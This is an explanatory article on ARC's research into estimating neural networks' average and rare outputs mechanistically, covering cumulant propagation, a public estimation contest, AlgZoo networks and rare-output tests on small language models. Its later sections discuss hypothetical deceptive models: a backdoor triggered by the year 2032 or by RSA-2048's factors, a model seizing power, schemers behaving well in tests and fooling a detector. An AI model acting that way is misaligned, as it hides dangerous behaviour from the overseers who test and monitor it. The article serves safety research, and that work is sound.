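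In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study a problem closer to ARC's goal. (Wilson Wu is not the Wu who estimated the accuracy of a small transformer.) The task is to estimate the average value of each output of a particular network, given its weights, when the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with L hidden layers of n neurons each. Its weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common way to initialize a network before training.

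The problem is to estimate an average over inputs for a network with fixed weights. The answer differs from one network to the next, so the algorithm has to read the weights to find it. Most earlier theory of random networks instead averages over possible weights for a fixed input, which describes a typical network.

The method adapts the cumulant propagation that ARC introduced in 2022 for arithmetic circuits. It propagates the cumulants of the neurons' values from each layer to the next without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the distribution is from normal.

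A tiny network shows how this works when the summary contains only means and covariances. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal inputs. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, then applies ReLU to get h₁ and h₂. A neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂).

1. **First multiplication by weights.** Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. These values are exact.
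2. **Means and variances after ReLU.** A standard normal variable has a mean of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 after ReLU, and its mean square is 0.5. Both h₁ and h₂ therefore have mean 0.399 and variance 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341. These values are exact too.
3. **Covariance after ReLU.** ReLU passes on a change in its input only when the input is positive, which is half of the time. The method therefore multiplies the covariance by ½ for each neuron, which gives 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15. The true value is 0.18.
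4. **Second multiplication by weights.** The sum h₁ + h₂ has mean 0.798 and an estimated variance of 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.15 ≈ 0.98.
5. **Second ReLU.** The method treats the sum as normal, with this mean and variance, and calculates a mean of 0.916 after ReLU. The true mean is 0.798, because h₁ + h₂ is never negative and ReLU leaves it unchanged.

The final estimate is 15% too high, mostly because the normal curve in step 5 assigns a probability of about 21% to negative sums that can't occur. Both approximations improve as the network gets wider. In a layer with 256 neurons, each neuron in the next layer sums 256 contributions with random signs, and by the central limit theorem that sum is close to normal. The covariance between two neurons is also small, typically around 1/√256, or about 0.06, so the shortcut in step 3 is off by about 2%.

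The method can track more cumulants to correct the remaining error. The sum h₁ + h₂, for example, is lopsided, with a long tail above its mean and nothing below zero, and its third-order cumulant measures this asymmetry. The user chooses the highest order K. With K = 1 the method tracks the means and one overall figure for the variance, with K = 2 it adds all the covariances, and with K = 3 it adds the three-way relationships. The number of cumulants grows as nᴷ, so each extra order takes about n times as much computation.

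A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network widens. In the example, the shortcut from step 3 would give a variance of 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.25 instead of 0.341. The method therefore calculates variances separately, as in step 2, and takes similar care with higher-order cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, it also tracks one summary figure from the next order up. When Wu and colleagues removed these refinements, the error stopped falling with width and the method no longer kept up with sampling. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the team found the refinements only because it was trying to beat sampling.

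### What the theorem covers

A forward pass takes about n² steps when the depth is fixed, so sampling needs time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version of their method matches this. Their factorized version stores the largest table of cumulants in compressed form and takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n faster than sampling. This speedup applies when the target error is small enough that sampling would need at least about n² runs.

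The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed while the width grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee for any particular width. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although the team believes that with more work the proof would extend to other functions. The weights must be independent and normally distributed. The error is an average over random networks, so an individual network could have a much larger one. The target error can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

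### How the method did in experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, with K from 1 to 4. They found the true averages by running each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning additions and multiplications.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was around 10 to 100, and sometimes over 100. The advantage held for budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Quasi-Monte Carlo, an established improvement on sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly, gained only a factor of 1 to 10. With eight hidden layers, the method fell behind sampling once K reached 4.

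As the theory predicts, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ in wide networks. Results were similar with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh. For these functions, the method estimates some one-dimensional averages by evaluating a formula at 100 fixed points. The paper concedes that this step is arguably not mechanistic, and without a definition of "mechanistic" the question can't be settled, even for ARC's own best example.

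These comparisons count FLOPs rather than running time, and they assume efficient code, which the team did not write, for handling symmetric tables of numbers. On actual hardware, the method still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but ARC acknowledges that it is often slower. The team attributes most of the slowness to unoptimized code, so speed is probably a smaller problem than the loss of accuracy with depth.

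The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. The team replaced the final ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeds 3, so that the average output became the probability of a rare event. In networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, they gave cumulant propagation with K = 3 about the same budget as 5,695 sampled inputs. At that budget, plain sampling is worse than always guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700.

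Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities of about 2 in a million. It was more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities fell to around 2 in a hundred million. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero. One alternative used samples to estimate the mean and variance before the final test, and then assumed a normal distribution. A second also estimated the third-order cumulant from samples. It did better than the first, but not as well as cumulant propagation, so the gain came partly from using the third-order cumulant and partly from calculating it more accurately than is possible by sampling.

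This result partly answers the worry that an estimator could achieve a low squared error on rare failures by always returning zero, since the method clearly beat that strategy. But the rare event in this test is a relatively easy kind to estimate. It happens when a value lands far out in the tail of a smooth, nearly normal distribution, where the shape of the rest of the distribution is a good guide to the tail. A network that misbehaves only on one particular long phrase would have almost the same low-order cumulants as a network that never misbehaves.

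The team also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They adjusted the smaller network's weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two, without running either. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are only reliable for random networks and the smaller network stops being random as it learns.

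### Where the method fails

The method's main weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, and their experiments roughly agree. Doubling the number of layers would then multiply the squared error by eight when K = 3, whereas sampling's error does not grow with depth. The method also does poorly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. It is an open question whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the depth grows without limit, or when the width is fixed and the target error goes to zero.

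The question is also open for other architectures. In 2025 ARC expected random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, to be much harder than MLPs, because reusing the weights makes it easier for interesting structure to arise by chance. Recurrent networks can also carry out any computation, so a solution for them might be a large step towards the general principle.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

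To find better methods for deep networks, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a public contest in May 2026. Entrants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every neuron in the last layer. The organizers compare the estimates with averages from a very large number of sampled inputs. An entry's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, and lower scores are better. The multiplier has a minimum so that an inaccurate entry can't win by using very little compute.

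| Round | Width | Layers | Budget per network (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

The budget was enough for about 65,000 forward passes in every round. The rules allow any method, including sampling, and encourage entrants to use language models. For the final ranking, the organizers run each team's chosen entry on new networks, so the public leaderboard does not decide the prizes. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* puts the total prize money at more than $150,000. Some of it goes to the best algorithmic ideas instead of the best scores, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

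Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. The organizers report in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. One participant compiled a more detailed survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, with help from a language model. The figures below are squared errors on the public leaderboard's networks, and the entries used different shares of the budget.

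| Approach in Phase 1 | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Best-documented new form of cumulant propagation | 26.6 |
| Organizers' sampling reference | 6.5 |
| Evenly spread directions (skye_nygaard) | 2.4 |
| Evenly spread directions with an analytic correction | 1.9 |
| Top entry after the final public rescoring | 0.36 |

Many strong entries improved on sampling by choosing the inputs more carefully. Doubling the input of a ReLU network of this kind doubles its output, so an estimator can average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that replaces random directions with a fixed set of very evenly spread ones. The complete set has 66,048 directions, in 129 groups that each contain 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. The set is the same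 for every network, so this part of the method doesn't use the weights. After the discount for unused budget, the entry scored 4.2 times better than the sampling reference.

Another team ran the network on the evenly spread directions and also estimated the ninth-layer averages analytically from the weights. The gap between the sampled and estimated averages indicated how unrepresentative the chosen inputs were. The team projected this gap forward to the last layer and subtracted part of it, which reduced the final error by 17.6%. Several other teams also switched from using analytic estimates as answers to using them to improve sampling. Some used them to predict which neurons would almost always be active or inactive, then used less computation on those neurons.

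The top entry in the table had about one-eighteenth the error of the sampling reference, but its author had not published the method when the survey appeared in August. Two entries with far lower errors had disappeared from the leaderboard during the rescoring. These are public scores, and AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on new networks when it announced Phase 2.

The failure of cumulant propagation in Phase 1 is consistent with the theorem, which requires the width to be very large compared with the depth, but it shows how restrictive that requirement is. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant found that the error of the organizers' method with K = 3 grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 with successive doublings of the depth, up to 32 layers. The last figure is worse than the factor of eight that Wu and colleagues conjectured. With K = 4, the method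 ran out of memory.

Another participant compared a simple analytic method with sampling at a much smaller budget than the contest's, equal to about 512 forward passes at width 256. The two were about equally accurate in networks with 32 layers. At width 1,024, the analytic method was at least as accurate as sampling in networks with up to about 48 layers. The contest's larger budget favored sampling, because sampling improves with every extra run and an analytic method of fixed order does not.

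Cumulant propagation can be improved. The version in the table replaces the fourth-order cumulants with a compressed approximation. In a test on 30 new networks, its error was 48% lower than that of the organizers' K = 4 method, and it used a small fraction of the compute. Its error was still about eight times higher than that of the evenly spread directions.

One team also measured the room for improvement by giving an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer, which no real entry could have. Its score was 0.55 × 10⁻⁷, about three times worse than the top entry's 0.18 × 10⁻⁷. Adding each neuron's true third- and fourth-order cumulants improved the score to about 0.08 × 10⁻⁷. Together, these statistics are therefore enough to beat the top entry, but nobody has found a way to calculate them accurately through 32 layers.

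For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. They still expected 16 layers to be a challenge. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and according to a participant's post, the winners were to be announced on 15 November.

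## How well does this work on trained networks and rare outputs?

Trained networks have structure that an explanation can describe, unlike the random networks in ARC's contest. So far, ARC has turned such explanations into good estimates only for networks with a few dozen weights.

### The AlgZoo networks

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that ARC trained on four simple tasks. ARC has spent by far the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. In the sequence 2, 5, 3, for example, the right answer is "third". Large language models can do such tasks easily, so ARC regards fully explaining these networks as practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model.

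The second-largest-number networks are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and keep a short list of d hidden values. At each step, the network multiplies the hidden values by a table of weights, adds a multiple of the new number to each result, and applies ReLU. After the last number, the network uses another table to turn the hidden values into a score for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score. For a sequence of n numbers, the network has d² + d + nd weights.

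An explanation must give a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy on normally distributed random numbers. ARC judges this estimate by squared error and surprise accounting.

| Hidden values | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | What ARC achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Estimate far cheaper than sampling; full understanding |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Estimate roughly matches sampling; more or less full understanding |
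| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial understanding; no adequate estimate |

The 40-bit explanation is for the ten-parameter network. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to +1 or −1, which shows how the method works. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the hidden values after the first number are 3 and 0. At the next step they become −3 + 5 = 2 and 3 − 5 = −2, and ReLU changes the −2 to 0. The first position's score is the first hidden value minus the second, which is 2, and the second position's score is the reverse, −2. The first position has the higher score, which is correct because 3 is the smaller number.

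The trained network does almost the same thing, but for some inputs it multiplies the two numbers by factors that differ by about one part in 2,048 before comparing them. This tilts the line between its two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The inputs it gets wrong lie in two thin wedges, which together make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions, or about one in 13,000. Calculating this fraction takes a handful of operations, whereas estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

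This analysis divides the network's inputs into regions where the output is a linear function of the input, and checks the regions one at a time. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, so the approach soon requires too much computation. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries, which let one calculation cover several regions. The analysis also led to a better network, built by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

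### Where ARC got stuck

Checking regions is infeasible for the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for hidden values with a recognizable meaning. Two of them always add up to the largest number so far. At each step, one becomes the previous maximum and the other becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. For the inputs 2, 5, 3, the pair goes from (0, 2) to (2, 3) to (5, 0).

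Other neurons use this pair to calculate the maximum with one recent number left out. These values are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest number becomes the maximum. In the example, the maximum stays at 5 without the 2 or the 3, but drops to 3 without the 5. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is right 99% of the time.

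However, the handmade network has 22 hidden values and the trained one has 16. ARC found a clear role for only five of the 16 and could not match most of the other 11 to parts of the handmade network. Most of those 11 have much denser connections. ARC's descriptions of the five are also approximate, and it did not account for the resulting errors, which matter more for the more complex neurons. ARC therefore has some idea of how the trained network works but cannot calculate from the weights that the network should be right 95.3% of the time.

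ARC has invited others to try. Keane found that setting every input except the two largest to zero raises the accuracy to 100%, while disabling almost any part of the network lowers it sharply. The network also seems to represent its answer in two different ways, depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. These findings are useful clues, but Keane describes the account as still lengthy and involving a fair amount of hand-waving.

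ARC's challenge is to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough. Christiano wrote in 2026 that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He added, in the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, that he didn't think any other interpretability approach could handle them either.

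This is still a future milestone despite ARC's success on the two smallest networks, because people worked out those explanations by hand. Christiano wants methods that run automatically and can handle ever larger models given more computation. He says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself.

### Training only the second layer

ARC has also studied trained networks theoretically. In 2025 it considered networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. ARC wants an estimator that matches sampling for any choice of second-layer weights, on average over the random first layer. As in the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, it also wants an algorithm that produces the explanation from the training run.

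Cumulant propagation doesn't work here. It works only when low-order cumulants, such as means and variances, matter most, as they do in wide random networks. But someone choosing the second-layer weights can make the neurons' contributions reinforce each other.

For example, suppose the weighted sum that reaches the output is 1,000 for one input in a million and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 0.001 and its variance is about 1. Its third-order cumulant is about 1,000 and its fourth-order cumulant is about a million, so the cumulants grow with order. A method that tracked only the mean and variance would treat the sum as normally distributed, assign almost no probability to a value near 1,000, and miss the kind of rare behavior that ARC wants to detect.

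ARC's alternative approximates the sum by a high-degree polynomial in the inputs. The explanation π lists the polynomial's coefficients, and the estimator uses them to calculate the cumulants. π can hold all the coefficients the estimator needs if the budget, measured in runs of the network, is smaller than the number of hidden neurons. ARC believes it can also learn the coefficients alongside training.

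Each cumulant is an infinite sum of terms built from these coefficients, and the unsolved problem is how to approximate that sum quickly enough. If the hidden layer is far larger than the input, the estimator can do so by brute force in the time allowed. Otherwise it needs a shortcut, and in 2025 ARC had made substantial progress towards one but did not have a complete solution. Even a complete solution might be slower than sampling in practice, because the algorithm is likely to be complicated. This case is still important for the theory because the estimator relies on π here.

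### A failure too rare to sample

The main reason to want such estimates is to measure failures that testing would never reveal. ARC imagines a catastrophe detector, a second AI system that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The average of these values over an input distribution is the model's catastrophe rate.

Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the model and detector shows that the conditions are independent, the catastrophe rate is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that rate directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating each condition's probability separately would take about 3 million in total. The result would be rough, because a million runs would produce only about one example of each condition. With 100 million runs for each condition,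 the error in the product would be about 17%.

The shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Two independent conditions this rare would coincide only once in a trillion runs, so sampling could not confirm independence. The evidence would have to come from the structure itself.

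### Why matching sampling is not enough

The matching sampling principle would not by itself guarantee a useful estimate in such a case. If an event has a small probability p, the typical error of sampling with m runs is about √(p/m), so an estimator that only has to match sampling may be wrong by that much. In the example, p is 10⁻¹⁸ and m is 3 million, so the permitted error is about 6 × 10⁻¹³, more than half a million times p.

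A method that always answers "zero" has an error of p, so it passes the test as long as p ≤ √(p/m), or m ≤ 1/p. Reducing the permitted error to a tenth of p takes 100/p runs, or 10²⁰ in this example.

ARC's hope for rare events therefore depends on doing much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure, which it expects to do. In random networks, cumulant propagation's errors on some rare events were already far smaller than they needed to be to match sampling, but there is no comparable result yet for a trained network of substantial size.

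### A test on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is the main test of rare-event estimates on language models. It used transformers with one, two and four layers. These models read a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) and give each of 48,262 possible next tokens a score called a logit. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output. The task was to estimate how often the output would be a particular token.

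They defined eight input distributions. One produces random hexadecimal characters, another produces Python code fragments that end in a colon, and others produce English words, Spanish words, or "He screamed" followed by capital letters. In every distribution, each token is drawn independently, so the text is mostly nonsense.

Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to find the true token probabilities. They selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, so plain sampling would rarely produce the target.

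Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs the target exactly when the first token is one that normally appears there once in a million inputs. Drawing that token half of the time makes the target appear in half of the runs. Each appearance then counts as 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the average is 10⁻⁶, the target's true probability.

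Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) calculates how much each possible token, at each position, tends to raise the target's logit. It makes tokens that raise the logit more likely, but still draws the token at each position independently. This can fail if the target depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) handles combinations by taking a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs with a higher target logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

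The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, record its internal values or logits, and extrapolate to cases outside that sample. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit. It treats this gap as roughly normally distributed and estimates how often the target would have the highest logit.

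Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the presumption of independence to the internal values just before the logits. It splits each run's values into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. Any first part can then be paired with any second part, so 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion combinations. QLD estimates the target's probability as the fraction of combinations that would produce it, using sorting to avoid checking them one by one. If both parts contribute equally to the target, an event with a probability of one in a billion needs only about 32,000 runs. If only one part matters, QLD has no advantage over plain sampling.

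Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row shows the best possible constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
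|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD (activation extrapolation) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD (activation extrapolation) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD at every size, and GLD was barely better than a constant guess. Errors were large even for the best methods. Judging by a second, logarithm-based measure, MHIS was typically off by a factor of about 5 on the four-layer model, QLD by 9, and the constant guess by 14. QLD also performed relatively worse as the models got deeper, and with four layers it was hardly better than a constant guess on two of the eight distributions.

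When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, its accuracy improved at first but leveled off while still worse than that of importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption was limiting its accuracy. Being uncorrelated is a weaker condition than being independent, as the circuit examples from ARC's theory also show.

Matolcsi counts the study as a negative result for ARC's methods, which seems fair, but the study tests only a crude version of them. QLD analyzes only the last step of the model's computation. It also estimates the distribution of internal values from samples, so it would not count as mechanistic under ARC's later rule.

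Importance sampling can give a positive estimate only if it finds inputs that produce the target output. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability. Wu and Hilton therefore still see promise in activation extrapolation. They also note that real concerns involve long outputs and realistic text, whereas their experiments used single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were sampled independently.

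### The ranking depends on the scoring

The importance-sampling methods also benefited from an adjustment to their outputs. They often returned exactly zero, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test on the same models and distributions without this adjustment. They used a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates.

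They also introduced a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of internal values and keeps those that come closest to producing the target. Then it copies the survivors, changes the copies slightly, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the survival rates, so nine stages with a survival rate of one in ten give one in a billion. The changes follow a distribution fitted to the model's usual internal values, but one that makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution would.

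The importance-sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, QLD beat the new method because QLD tends to overestimate.

This is more encouraging for methods that work with a model's internal values, and the choice of loss is a practical matter. Someone checking for catastrophes may well accept false alarms to avoid missing a real danger. But Parulekar and Liu stress that their method provides diagnostic evidence and does not certify a model. It can reach internal values that no actual text would produce, and its fitted distribution may be wrong where it matters most. The estimates of the true probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest events. If an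 event has a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs yield only about four examples, so the estimate has a standard error of about 48%.

### Training against the estimate

ARC wants to use such estimates to change a model as well as to measure it. In its simple starting scheme, one process searches for input distributions with a high catastrophe rate, another adjusts the model to lower the rate on those distributions, and the two repeat in a loop. ARC recognizes that a sufficiently clever model might fool the detector, and treats that as a separate problem.

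If the estimate comes from importance sampling, the loop amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the model on them. Training with an estimate based on the model's structure could in principle lower the rate of a failure that nobody has found an example of. This is why Wu and Hilton stayed interested in activation extrapolation even though it did worse in their tests.

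*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behavior in a test, developers would have to forge convincing documents from 2032, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies. With a good estimator, they would need only a distribution that includes some convincing documents. They could randomize the details they can't predict, such as the president's name. Suppose three neurons each check one detail, and the model behaves badly if all three are active. The estimator could detect this from the weights and assign the bad behavior a positive probability, even if no one ever found an input that activated all three neurons. Developers could then use training to remove the behavior.

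Training will exploit any systematic error in the estimator, so it might lower the estimate without making the model safer. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview therefore calls for an adversarially robust estimator. Matolcsi also doubts that the search for distributions is feasible, because someone would have to describe a complicated distribution of realistic inputs and suspect that the model fails somewhere on it, without being able to identify a single failure.

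### Do tiny probabilities disappear in the error?

Matolcsi's objection to the training loop uses an example from Christiano. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has found. Suppose a model behaves perfectly until it sees the two primes and then tries to seize power. The model could recognize the primes with one multiplication, but the developers can't include them in a test. If they tried random primes of the right size, the chance of hitting a correct one would be below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

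With a perfect estimator, this plan would therefore raise the estimated catastrophe rate by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. Any real estimator has vastly larger errors. For example, if the model's other failures had a total rate of 10⁻¹², an estimate accurate to 1% could be off by 10⁻¹⁴. Removing the plan would not detectably change the estimate, so training would create almost no pressure to remove it. Matolcsi writes that ARC acknowledged the problem and expected more sophisticated versions of the method to deal with it, but that he knew of no proposed solution.

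One possible reply is to change the distribution so that the signal is no longer rare. Hilton points out that developers may be able to define a distribution by a property even if they can't produce an example from it. They could specify "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros", and might be able to use an estimator to reason about such inputs. They could also specify inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048. Every input would then contain the signal, and the catastrophe rate would no longer be tiny. But this works only if the developers or an automated search can find the right property, and the signal could be any of an enormous number of possibilities. Hilton says that one of the objections that concern him most is that small estimates could get lost in the noise, although he reports that Christiano still expects to resolve it.

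Christiano's more recent comments suggest a different use of the estimator, assessing the situation the model is actually in. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, he describes asking how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated the current incident. He expects this probability to spike when a model starts trying to take over. On the day the factors appeared, the estimator would be assessing an input that contains them, so it would not matter how rare they were beforehand. This would replace advance training with continuous monitoring, which has to be fast enough to stop the model in time. Christiano also notes that monitoring could miss a takeover that an investigation would not reveal.

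Matolcsi worries more broadly that good estimates may be impossible even for much less exotic events. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes at least a hundred words that end in a threat to kill the user. He sees no way to add up the probabilities of the many different and unlikely stories that could lead to that ending. ARC usually answered that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows" about the probability. Matolcsi, who spent more than a year at ARC, says he still can't explain what that means.

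## What stands in the way for systems trained on real data?

ARC chose the input distribution for every AlgZoo network, so it can write that distribution down exactly. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of that text. Matolcsi thinks this is where ARC's agenda is most likely to fail. Several answers in Christiano's 2026 reply differ from what ARC believed while Matolcsi worked there.

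### Facts that a network can't explain

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues the word "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason involves the 2008 American election and the events leading up to it, which nobody could work out from the model's weights. The weights reflect only that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training data. ARC calls such a fact an empirical regularity, and an explanation of the model has to take it as given.

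But there must be limits on what an explanation can take as given. Suppose a model behaves well in every test. If developers may call this an empirical regularity too, they can declare the explanation complete without examining why the model behaves well. A model that behaves well in tests only as a step towards gaining power would then get the same explanation as an honest one. Matolcsi reports that ARC often shelved its hardest questions until it could solve the problem of empirical regularities, on which it made little progress.

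At that time ARC expected to treat even some logical facts as inexplicable, such as the rule of thumb that a chess queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano now describes this as scary. The value of a queen follows from the rules of chess, and if ARC accepted it as a brute fact, it would have no clear reason not to accept "the model tells the truth" as one too.

ARC has since abandoned that position. Christiano thinks a purely computational system, in which programs define everything including the inputs, contains no empirical regularities, so ARC has to explain all of its learned structure. For example, ARC should be able to work out mechanistically that a chess network is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent if it loses its queen. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, he expects the mechanistic part of this work to be just as hard as for a language model. Such a system would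 at least be a fair test, because ARC could not excuse a failure by calling the unexplained part an empirical regularity.

### Simple facts and complicated ones

For a network trained on real data, Christiano wants one part of the system to learn facts about the data and the other to take those facts as given and work out mechanistically how the network behaves. He thinks ARC needs only a preference for simple facts, not a rule for which facts are acceptable.

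A tiny share of a model's parameters can represent a simple fact like "Obama follows Barack". The claim "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it involves the whole model. Surprise accounting measures complexity in bits, so the two can be roughly compared. Picking two words from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 31 bits, while specifying a trillion 16-bit weights can take up to 16 trillion bits.

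The model's good behavior could in principle be a fact about the data. The source might draw an input at random, check whether the model would behave well on it, and draw again if not. Christiano points out that no sensible learning method would choose such a complicated hypothesis. He expects the method to learn a giant collection of small facts like "Obama follows Barack", and the explanation would have to derive the model's performance from those.

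This reply works only if hypotheses about the data can't refer to the model. ARC's estimator has access to the weights, so if a hypothesis could refer to them, one line would be enough to exclude every input on which the model misbehaves. ARC would have to keep the two parts of the system strictly separate, and it has not yet built a system that does this.

Sometimes there is also no simpler explanation to learn, as with memorized facts that only a lookup table can explain. Christiano doesn't think this matters for safety, because misalignment requires interesting internal work, such as planning and inference, and the resulting behavior should follow from a smaller set of facts. He says ARC could test this fairly quickly once it can explain networks in computational settings.

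### How much should an explanation cover?

Matolcsi's next objection is that the search for an explanation could spend its effort on theories the model never learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and it uses both facts but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search that rewards better explanations might therefore spend its time rediscovering Newton's physics. ARC wants the search to use only a small share of the training budget, and the search could use up that share before reaching anything related to deception.

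ARC could try to explain only the model's reasoning and ignore what it has learned about the world, but Matolcsi doubts that anyone can separate the two. Some facts about the world also matter for safety. For example, to estimate how likely a model is to receive a signal to start a coup, ARC would need to explain what the model has learned about the inputs it will see. The model's reasoning, like human psychology, probably also contains countless oddities that would take enormous work to explain.

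ARC's usual answer was that an explanation only has to cover what the model itself knows. Matolcsi worries that this treats the model too much like a person. It is also unclear what "knows" means for networks as small as those in AlgZoo.

One commenter defended ARC's plan by comparing it to ordinary training. As gradient descent reduces the loss, which measures the network's errors, the network memorizes that "Obama" follows "Barack" but learns a general rule for falling apples and falling pears, without anyone specifying when to do which. The commenter argued that a search for explanations might make similar trade-offs if it had a suitable loss. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training tends to find simple solutions that perform well, and a scheming model can be one of them. The search for explanations would have to uncover the scheming, which doesn't improve performance, without wasting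 effort on everything else that doesn't.

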